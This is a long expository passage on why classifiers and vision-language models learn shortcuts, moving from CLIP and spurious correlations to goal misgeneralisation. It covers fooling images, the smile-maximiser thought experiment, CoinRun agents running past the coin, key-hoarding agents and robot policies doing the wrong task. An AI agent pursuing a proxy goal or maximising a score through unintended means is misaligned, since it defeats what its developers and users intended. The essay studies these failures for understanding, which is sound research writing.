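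Another limit is that all the heads may fail to learn the intended rule. Lee, Yao and Finn also tried collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. They trained four heads, and the best one scored 53.4% on the hardest picture, a tiny photograph. Guessing would score 50%, and they put the achievable score at 68.7%. If muzzles are hard enough to detect compared with everything else in a photograph, a person might have only bad rules to choose from.

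Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a related idea, concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those it was learned in. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a system that recognises hot dogs and is then shown a new combination of sausage and bread. In another example, a system trained on videos of happy people might learn the goal of making people happy or the goal of producing more such videos. The videos fit the second goal better, but Armstrong argues that the system would be safer if it kept the first as a possibility and pursued both.

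That is possible with happiness and videos, because a system can produce both. It is harder with pets, because a dark dog can go in only one pile. It would be sensible to set the dog aside and ask someone, as DivDis does. Shamsi and colleagues instead keep several adjusted versions of a network and combine their answers, which improved accuracy on distorted pictures by roughly one to four points. If one version sorted by species and another by fur colour, their average for a dark dog might be near 50%. That is better than a confident mistake, but it doesn't show which rule the person wanted.

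### Learning what each animal looks like

An ordinary classifier learns to predict a label from a picture. A generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like, then picks the label under which a new picture would be more probable. This uses Bayes' rule, as Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning does. Li, Kumar and Pathak built generative classifiers from diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, given their labels. To classify a new picture, the computer adds noise to it and has the model estimate that noise, once with the label "dog" and once with "cat". It repeats this with different noise and picks the label that gives the smaller average error.

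The method addresses the problem that learning stops once an easy feature has brought the loss down. Fur colour may be enough to tell light dogs from dark cats, but to reconstruct a dog, a model also has to learn about heads, legs and background objects such as sofas. On a collection of online comments, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the slopes for typical examples soon shrank towards zero in the ordinary classifier, but not in the generative one.

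Learning about heads doesn't guarantee that the classifier will rely on them. Take the toy classifier with one number for fur and one for head shape. Suppose that fur values are normally distributed around $m_1$ for dogs and $-m_1$ for cats, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and that head values are similar, with $m_2$ and $\sigma_2$. If the two vary independently within each species, and dogs and cats are equally common, the score for "dog" is

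$$s = \frac{2m_1x_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{2m_2x_2}{\sigma_2^2}$$

Let $m_1$ be 1 and $m_2$ be 0.2, as before, and let $\sigma_1$ be 0.5. A typical dark dog has a fur value of −1, which contributes −8, and a head value of 0.2. If head shape varies little within a species, with $\sigma_2 = 0.05$, the head value contributes 32 and the answer is "dog". If head shape varies more, with $\sigma_2 = 0.15$, the head value contributes only 3.6 and the answer is "cat". So a faint feature can outweigh a stronger one if it is consistent enough within each species.

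Li, Kumar and Pathak found the same preference in simple artificial data. When the intended feature varied little, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while the ordinary method needed thousands. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one, even on familiar data.

The table shows their results on five standard collections. "Difficult" means either the worst group or data from a new source, depending on the collection.

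| Task | Ordinary, familiar | Generative, familiar | Ordinary, difficult | Generative, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tumours in tissue samples | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

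These results are impressive because nobody told the classifiers which shortcut to avoid or used the difficult cases to choose settings. The Waterbirds scores aren't comparable with Sagawa and colleagues', since all the networks here were trained from scratch. The image models were much larger than the ordinary networks, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds.

The gains vary, though. On hair colour, an ordinary network trained on each category equally often came within half a point of the generative classifier. On comments, the generative classifier lost nearly 11 points of accuracy on familiar examples. It is also slow because it runs the model many times for each label, and Li, Kumar and Pathak say it currently needs an impractical amount of computation.

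An unnoticed shortcut is less of a problem for this method than for most of the others, provided that the features people care about are more consistent than the shortcut. Muzzles are probably more consistent than grass, but they would not be more consistent than a logo printed in the same place on every dog photograph.

### What the sentence had already supplied

A person told to sort dogs from cats would need almost none of this help. They know that fur colour doesn't matter and that a dog would still be a dog at another shelter. Kim and colleagues had to express the first fact as a penalty on colour information. Worst-group training gets it from group labels, and DivDis relies on someone to say whether a dark dog counts as a dog. Invariance methods try to recover the second fact by comparing data from different sources. A generative classifier doesn't need anyone to answer such questions,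 but it works best if "dog" names a kind of thing with a fairly consistent appearance, which is roughly what a child assumes about a new word.

Each remedy therefore puts part of what a person understands by "sort dogs from cats" into a form that training can use. A person also knows to ignore collars, cushions, copyright tags and file sizes without being given a list.

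## Giving the goal in words to a model trained on language

Every remedy so far required someone to turn part of the request into labels, groups or penalties for training. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures together with text, can take the request in words. Renaming the "cat" and "dog" folders would have made no difference in the Kaggle contest, but it would ruin the sorting by a vision-language model, because the names are its only information about which categories to use.

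### Matching pictures with captions

The best-known early example is CLIP, a model from the AI company OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers built it. They collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with accompanying text. For variety, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and the titles of Wikipedia articles, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The text was whatever people had already written to go with the pictures, and nobody labelled them for the project.

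CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP treats each list as a vector and scales it to length one, so multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

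Before training, the two encoders' outputs are unrelated. Each training step compares every picture in a batch of $N$ pairs with every text, then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the other $N^2 - N$ combinations. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each involved over a billion comparisons.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of picture $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a scaling factor that training also adjusts. The contrastive loss is

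$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

This is cross-entropy again, with probabilities from softmax. In the first term, the batch's captions are the categories for picture $i$, and in the second, the batch's pictures are the categories for caption $i$.

A batch of two pairs might contain a dog picture captioned "Rex at the beach" and a cat picture captioned "our cat asleep". If the dog picture scores 4 with its own caption and 1 with the other, and the cat picture scores 3 with its own and 2 with the other, then the dog picture's loss is 0.05, the cat picture's is 0.31 and each caption's is 0.13. The loss for the batch is the average of these four, about 0.15. The next training step will mostly push the cat picture away from the caption about Rex.

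Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. That is much harder, since people write many different things next to a photograph of a dog. The network learned to recognise ImageNet's categories about 12 times more slowly than with the contrastive loss.

### From a request to an answer

To sort pets with CLIP, someone writes two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers, and the image encoder does the same for each picture. The classifier then picks the caption whose numbers are more similar to the picture's.

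Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.25 with the dog caption and 0.22 with the cat caption (these are invented figures). With a scaling factor of 100, the highest that CLIP allows, the scores are 25 and 22, and

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{22}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

Each score is a weighted sum of the picture's features, as in the one-layer classifier described at the start, but here the weights come from the caption. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder therefore generates a classifier from a description of its categories. No programmer knew how to write this translation from English into arithmetic by hand, but the network learned it from captions.

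The wording of the caption makes some difference. "Boxer" can mean a breed of dog or a kind of athlete, and the text encoder cannot distinguish the two from the word alone. Adding "a type of pet" to the caption helped. On ImageNet, writing "a photo of a" before each category name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 phrasings raised it by another 3.5 points.

Giving the categories in words also makes them easy to change. A photo of a goat might have similarities of 0.20 and 0.17 with the dog and cat captions, and CLIP would then label it "dog" with 95% confidence, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. If someone adds the caption "a photo of a goat" and it scores 0.27, the probability of "goat" is 99.9%, with no new training. Someone still has to think of goats, but they don't have to collect goat photos for training.

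Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, without giving it any labelled examples from the collection. It named the right breed 93.5% of the time, averaged over breeds. Naming the right breed also gets the species right, so its accuracy at telling dogs from cats must have been at least as high. CLIP also correctly classified 99.3% of the pictures in STL-10, a collection with equal numbers of pictures in ten everyday categories, including cats and dogs. Even if all its mistakes had been on cats and dogs, it would have classified 96.5% of the cat and dog pictures correctly.

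The researchers checked CLIP's results on such collections repeatedly during development, so these scores do not come from entirely fresh tests. They also looked for test pictures that were also in the training data, and found a typical overlap of about 2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Pets seem to be common in CLIP's training data, which makes them a favourable case.

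CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from category names alone was 76.2%, and by 2026 the best publicly available successors reached about 85%. Sorting ordinary photographs of dogs and cats no longer requires a training set made for the purpose. A person can type the request into a model that anyone can download and get results with few mistakes.

### What a caption communicates

Radford and colleagues told CLIP what to look for either by giving it the category's name or by using a handful of labelled pictures to train a small classifier on the image encoder's output. Averaged over 20 image collections, the name worked about as well as four labelled pictures per category.

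They expected a classifier given no examples to do worse than one given a single example, and they explain the result much as Quine might have. A picture contains many things at once, so with only a few examples "many different hypotheses can be consistent with the data", while a name specifies the concept directly.

For comparison, five people sorted the same pet photographs by breed. With only the breed names they got 53.7% right, presumably because few people know what breeds such as the Birman look like. Seeing one example of each breed raised that to 75.7%, and almost all the improvement was on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP had no comparable way to combine a name with an example. Replacing its captions with one or two labelled pictures usually lowered its accuracy.

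The name also helps with the problem of light dogs and dark cats. People on the internet write "dog" under pictures of both black Labradors and white poodles. Training pulls the list for "a photo of a dog" towards all of these pictures, so fur colour should largely cancel out. A developer who has pictures of only light dogs and dark cats can use the names instead of those pictures, which keeps the skew in them from doing harm.

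Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven collections that share categories with ImageNet but contain different kinds of picture, such as sketches and video frames. Ordinary networks are much less accurate on these than on ImageNet, and CLIP narrowed that gap by up to 75%. The team then trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but it fell from 88.9% to 84.2% on artistic renditions and from 60.2% to 57.4% on sketches. The classifier had apparently learned something from the labelled examples that wasn't true of the same objects outside ImageNet. Radford and colleagues said they didn't know whether spurious correlations explained this.

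They also warned in a footnote that a model used this way can exploit a coincidence that the test collection shares with the internet, though it can't exploit one found only in the test collection, since it never trained on that collection.

### Backgrounds come with the words

Someone who posts a picture of a duck on a pond is likely to mention the duck and leave out the pond. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trace a weakness of CLIP to this habit. CLIP's contrastive loss has no term for which part of a picture the caption describes. If most pictures with "duck" in the caption also contain water, matching the word to water lowers the loss, just as matching it to a bill does.

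Using only captions, one of the larger versions of CLIP correctly classified 88.6% of pictures on average in Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto water or forest, but only 27.6% in the worst group. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues had trained on the skewed pictures scored 60.0% on its worst group. CLIP had never trained on that skewed set, so its reliance on backgrounds must have come from its earlier training, the captions, or both. The captions may be partly responsible, because "landbird" is a rare word and both category names contain the name of a background. A person who had never seen these words might also look at the background first.

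SAGE, the paper's proposed remedy, tries many phrasings for each picture and keeps the few that produce the largest difference between the highest and lowest similarity. The reasoning is that a phrasing tied to the background will give a waterbird on land similar scores for both categories, while a better phrasing will separate them. Without any labels, SAGE raised the worst-group score of that version of CLIP from 27.6% to 47.8%. The average over five models rose from 36.7% to 44.9%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, and one model's score fell from 50.0% to 47.0%. A large difference shows that a phrasing strongly favours one answer, which the background can cause as easily as the bird.

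Writing in a picture is another possible source of confusion. During CLIP's development, Radford and colleagues noticed that it was learning to read. They turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of text, and a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder could tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones 80.5% of the time. A likely reason is that captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. But this means a picture of a cat under a sign that says "dog" partly matches both captions, and the contrastive loss gives the animal no priority over the sign.

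### Larger models

These faults might be limited to early models and disappear in larger ones. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available models, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on three tasks using captions alone in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. One task was ImageNet. Another was telling blonde from non-blonde hair in celebrity photographs, where hair colour is linked with gender. The third, UrbanCars, was telling city cars from country cars in artificial pictures with two misleading features, a city or country background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

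The table shows how closely a model's size and amount of training data correlated with its results. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | Hair colour, worst group | Type of car, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

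Larger models were clearly better at ImageNet, but size made practically no difference on the cars. With another set of captions, the last figure in the first row was 0.19 instead of 0.05, which is still weak. A high ImageNet score also wasn't much of a guide to how a model would do on the cars. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst groups of cars.

Models differ in many ways besides size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared larger and smaller versions of the same model trained on the same data. In 26 comparisons, the larger version did better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. On the worst group of cars, it did better 12 times and worse 13 times, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

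The results for different groups of cars suggest a reason. When the background and the second object both matched the car, the correlation between model size and performance was 0.52. When both conflicted with the car, it dropped to 0.16. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at using context, which helps as long as the context is right.

More training data helped even in the conflicting groups. The paper also gives much credit to careful data selection, because models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on their worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. It attributes this difference to filtering alone, which seems too strong, because the two collections were used to train different kinds of model. In the same study, models trained on CommonPool-1B and models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered version of the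 same kind of web data, both averaged 62.0% on the cars, although the filtered data was far better for the other two tasks.

The study makes it unlikely that size alone will remove shortcuts from models of this kind, at least up to 3.6 billion parameters. However, it did not test pets, its pictures of pasted cars are unusual, and whether a jeep is a country car is more debatable than whether a spaniel is a dog.

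### Umbrellas in the sunshine

The chatbots most people now use can also accept images. These large vision-language models usually connect an image encoder to a language model, so they can write an answer to a question instead of choosing between captions. They are much larger than CLIP and can take instructions about what to ignore.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues looked for spurious correlations in such models by starting from their mistakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures wrong. The team had GPT-4o pick out the errors that a misleading feature might explain, and people then narrowed these to 194. For example, a model may take a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine to be standing in the rain.

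To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten new pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case if any of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present. They then tested 15 models on the 124 remaining cases. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
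|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original pictures. The way the team chose the questions explains much of this. GPT-4o was bound to score badly on questions drawn from its own mistakes, and any model that falls for tempting wrong answers should score below chance. The low scores do show that other companies' models made many of the same mistakes. All 15 models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

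Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the prompt that the picture might contain misleading features, and asked the model to describe them before answering without relying on them. GPT-4o's score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and two other models' scores rose to about 50%, with little change on ordinary questions. No classifier in the Kaggle contest could have used such a warning, but even with it, these models were still wrong about half the time.

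Extra training raised accuracy more. After the team trained a Llama model on generated pictures for some of the cases, its accuracy on cases it had not seen rose from 41.6% to 80.0%. They suggest that it had learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to below 57%, which that skill should not cause. A model that had only learned to avoid the obvious answer would show the same pattern, because the obvious answer is usually right, for example that people holding umbrellas are standing in the rain.

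### Words as an aid to ordinary training

Small classifiers are still useful where a large model would be too slow or too hard to check, and language can help train them too. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with a language model whose parameters stay fixed.

In the explicit version, the language model turns a description of each category into a list of numbers. For any two pictures in a batch, training then compares the similarity of their visual features with the similarity of their categories' descriptions. If $S_v$ and $S_l$ are the tables of these two sets of similarities, the loss becomes

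$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the descriptions count. The implicit version has no extra penalty. Instead, the picture's features pass through a piece of the language model on their way to the final layer.

Both versions helped somewhat with shortcuts. On Waterbirds, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% with ordinary training to 18.2% with the explicit version and 20.2% with the implicit one. In a set of celebrity photographs where the women in training were mostly blonde and the men mostly not, accuracy for women who weren't blonde rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with the explicit version and 53.8% with the implicit one.

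The formula suggests why the gain on Waterbirds was so small. Suppose the descriptions of dogs and cats have a similarity of 0.8. Then $S_l$ contains a 1 for any two pictures of the same species and 0.8 for any other two. If all the dogs are light and all the cats dark, a network can match this table perfectly by giving every light animal one list of features and every dark animal another, with a similarity of 0.8 between them. The description may mention muzzles, but all that reaches the network is the 0.8. With more categories the table holds more information, and Gowda and colleagues found a clear benefit for ordinary accuracy in a collection of 200 categories, from 58.7% to 65.6%. (This argument doesn't explain the large gain on the celebrity photographs, which also had only two categories.)

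The word "muzzle" is useful only if something can find the muzzle in the picture. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses a large vision-language model for this. An expert writes a short description of how to recognise each category. The computer selects the training pictures on which the small classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts make pictures easy to classify. It makes a heatmap for each picture and divides the heatmap into a few regions. GPT-4o receives the picture, the regions and the expert's description, and judges which regions are irrelevant. In a knee X-ray, for instance, it might reject a region containing a hospital's tag.

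The rejected regions form a mask $A$, with $A_i = 1$ for a pixel that should not matter and 0 for the rest. Further training adds a penalty for relying on those pixels:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(A_i \,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \ln p_k\right)^2$$

For the one-layer classifier with a single score, the derivative is $(1-2p)\,w_i$. When the classifier is confident, $(1-2p)^2$ is close to 1, so the penalty is roughly the sum of the squared weights on the masked pixels, and training shrinks those weights.

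Koebler and colleagues report that this method reduced reliance on shortcuts in both artificial and medical pictures. It would suit the copyright tag on the horse pictures very well, because one sentence about what a horse looks like could replace marking the tag in every picture. It can't separate fur colour from the dog, because the mask works by location and the fur is on the dog. The method also depends on the judgement of GPT-4o, the same model whose mistakes supplied the cases for SpuriVerse.

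### Has the gap closed or moved?

One could argue that language closes the gap between what a person means and what a classifier learns, because many rules fit the same labelled photographs and the word "dog" picks out one of them. On this view, the remaining errors are ordinary imperfections that better data will reduce.

The opposing view is that the problem of specifying the goal has moved into pretraining, the earlier training on pictures and text. The model learned the word "dog" from examples too, with captions in place of labels, and the loss rewarded using anything in a picture that helped match it to its caption. Whatever usually appears alongside dogs on the internet could then become part of what the model learns the word to mean.

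CLIP's developers lean towards the second view. They describe it as a way to work around the fragility of neural networks, in the hope that a large enough training set will contain something like every picture the model ever meets. That hope failed for handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of them correctly, while a one-layer classifier trained directly on the pixels got 92.5%. The developers searched CLIP's training data and found almost nothing that looked like those digits.

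The evidence favours the second view, but moving the gap still helps a great deal. A shelter's own collection might have no dark dogs, while a collection of 400 million captioned pictures surely has thousands. For ordinary photographs of pets, the learned meaning of "dog" is so close to the usual one that the difference hardly matters. It matters more when the surroundings suggest the wrong answer, as they did for the waterbirds and the cars, and larger models have helped least in those cases.

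Moving the gap also makes it harder to inspect. Someone who trained a classifier on 25,000 photographs could look through them in an afternoon or two and might notice that all the dogs had light fur. Looking at each of CLIP's training pictures for one second would take nearly 13 years. Testing on more photographs from the internet wouldn't necessarily help, because they would share most of the same coincidences as the training pictures.

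## Whether understanding the words makes a system pursue the goal

A vision-language model sorts pictures of pets by answering a question about each one. If a shelter wanted a robot to take new arrivals to the kennels or the cattery, the robot would have to act on its answers as well as get them right. A system can have the concept "dog", meaning that something inside it separates dogs from other things. It can apply that concept when someone asks. It can also use the concept to choose its actions, so that the dogs end up in the kennels.

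People who understand an instruction usually pursue its goal, but a volunteer in a hurry may know which animals are dogs and still put every animal in the nearer building. A machine learning system may learn what a dog is from one kind of training and how to act from another, and the second may reward something that only happens to correlate with being a dog.

### Looking for the most doglike picture

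The crudest way to turn a concept into a goal is to have a program make a classifier's score for "dog" as high as possible. This requires a much better classifier than sorting does, because the program chooses the picture itself instead of receiving pictures from photographers. It picks whichever picture scores highest, even if that score is wrong.

Suppose one picture in a million is an odd pattern that the classifier scores higher than any real dog. About one in 80 tests with 12,500 pictures, the size of Kaggle's, would include such a pattern, and the mistake would lower the classifier's measured accuracy by 0.008 percentage points. But a program that searches ten million pictures for the one with the highest score will almost certainly pick one of these patterns.

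A program that can alter pictures doesn't need to get lucky. Take the one-layer classifier with 187,500 weights, and suppose each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001 and a plain grey picture scores zero. The program raises each pixel value by 0.05 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.05 where the weight is negative. The score is now

$$187{,}500 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 9.4$$

which gives "dog" a probability of 99.99%. A person would see a grey picture with faint speckles.

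Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran searches like this on real networks, including AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network. For each of the thousand categories, their program stored the picture that AlexNet had so far placed in that category with the most confidence. It then repeatedly took a stored picture, changed it at random, and kept the result if it scored higher than the stored picture for any category.

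In one version, the program changed each pixel independently. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was 21.6%, although pictures for 45 categories reached 99%. In another version, a formula turned each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns, and the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. On a simpler network for handwritten digits, both versions reached a median of 99.99% within 200 rounds.

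Hardly any of the pictures looked like their categories. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped they would, with some reason, since people on a website had bred recognisable pictures from the same kind of formula by choosing their favourites. The picture AlexNet labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one it labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to tell categories apart, so it can put a picture in a category using only the features that distinguish that category from the rest.

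Dogs and cats were harder to fake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have been more reliable on them because ImageNet has many pictures of them. Alternatively, ImageNet has so many breeds that a pattern that scores highly for one spaniel breed may also score highly for another, and softmax divides the confidence between them. If the second explanation is right, a classifier with only the categories "dog" and "cat" would lose this protection.

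One remedy is to add the fooling pictures to the training set under their own label. For digits this did not help, even after 15 rounds of retraining and new searches. For ImageNet it reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website, so it had apparently learned to detect the style of the formula. Combining three networks of different designs helped only partly, since a search still found pictures with at least 90% average confidence for 231 categories.

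These networks are more than a decade old, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily someone could fool a current one. The experiment does show that a network can classify photographs accurately and still give confident, nonsensical answers on other inputs. A program that tries to maximise the network's score will search beyond photographs and into those inputs.

### Smiles, and what people wanted from them

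In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building that recognition into more intelligent machines as their values. A well-known objection in AI alignment is that a powerful enough machine might get the highest score by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so a smiley would not fool it.

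The objection partly repeats the problem of dark dogs. Training pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats are equally consistent with counting a microscopic smiley as a smile and with not counting it. People reject the smiley because they know the purpose of recognizing smiles. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though her smile is only paint.

Hibbard's reply is somewhat persuasive. A machine that can build things out of molecules can presumably tell a person from a smiley face, and one that couldn't would probably fail at many simpler tasks first. But the capable machine's goal may come from a recogniser that people trained much earlier, when the machine was less capable. Learning later what those people meant would not by itself change the goal.

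A system that recognised human smiles perfectly and tried to maximise them could still go wrong, because surgery can fix a real face in a permanent smile. Similarly, a robot with a perfect concept of "dog" and the goal of getting as many dogs as possible into the kennels would have a reason to fetch the neighbours' dogs. The shelter only wanted the robot to put arriving animals in the right buildings. It could avoid this particular problem by having the robot classify each arrival and carry it to one of two places, without giving it anything to maximise.

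### Running past the coin

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train systems that act, called agents. An agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach.

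The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, as were the labels on light dogs and dark cats, but during training "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same points.

The agent did slightly better than one that couldn't see the coin, which would still bump into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, suggests that a small advantage in its own tests may only mean that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

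When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, even though an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

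The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Another maze experiment resembles the choice between species and fur colour. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the goal was to reach lines, the agent had learned the wrong thing, but nothing in training had distinguished lines from yellow objects.

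An agent can also end up pursuing a means to the intended goal rather than the goal itself. In one game, an agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

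### What the agent was pursuing

It may seem odd to say that a program with such habits has a goal. Langosco and colleagues make the claim testable by asking whether a goal explains the agent's path, $\tau$, better than a fixed set of reactions does. They compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

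Here $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible set of reactions, and $\eta$ is how plausible each was beforehand. If the agent earns little reward but the first probability is larger than the second, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. One test used artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the first probability was about eight million times the second. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the second was larger. The calculation becomes impractical for large systems. Also, a "goal" in this sense is only a good description of behaviour.

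In CoinRun, several goals fit the agent's behaviour equally well, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end of the level. Its training used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 pictures from the game, the critic's estimate was highest at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

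The CoinRun agent failed differently from the classifier that identified wolves by snow. The classifier had a bad concept of "wolf" and didn't pursue any goal, while the agent could still jump over obstacles and used that skill to get to the wrong place. But the agent's failure is weak evidence that a system can understand a goal and ignore it, because the experiments don't show that the agent had a concept of a coin.

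Some people dislike the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that the training levels had one natural continuation. "Go right" was a good generalisation from those levels, and it was wrong only relative to what the researchers intended. An agent can therefore need more information about their intent. *CoinRun* reports correct generalisation from an agent that used an algorithm for concept extrapolation, the approach Armstrong proposed. That agent kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information from them. Like DivDis, it had access to cases in which the two goals lead to different results.

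### Told to move the spoon

Robots that take written instructions are a closer test of whether understanding leads to action. Many now use a vision-language-action model, which adds motor control to a vision-language model. The model receives camera images and an instruction, and learns from recorded demonstrations. Its developers hope that what it learned about words from text and pictures will guide its movements.

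*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that three robot-control systems, when told to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator, all consistently picked up a can of Coke. They had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. The spoon task came from one part of the collection and the Coke task from another. Different laboratories recorded the parts separately, so the look of a scene often reveals which part it belongs to, and therefore which tasks are likely.

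Xing and colleagues measure this link with mutual information, scaled so that it is 1 when the task and the viewpoint determine each other and 0 when they are independent. For two collections that share no tasks or viewpoints, it equals

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two collections, in bits. If each collection has one task filmed from one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common and freely mixed, $C$ is 8 and the result is one third. The viewpoint still reveals the collection, but the robot now needs the instruction to choose among four tasks.

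More variety can also reduce performance. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, each viewpoint identified a single task, and one model's success on new combinations fell to zero.

They also trained a model called π0 on a real robot arm, pairing each of two camera positions with its own object and instruction. When they swapped the positions, the model succeeded on only 20% of attempts and often did the task it had learned from that camera position instead of the one it was given. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, it succeeded on 75% and no longer showed this shortcut. The new demonstrations didn't show either original object from the position missing in its training data. They seem to have helped because the camera position no longer determined the task.

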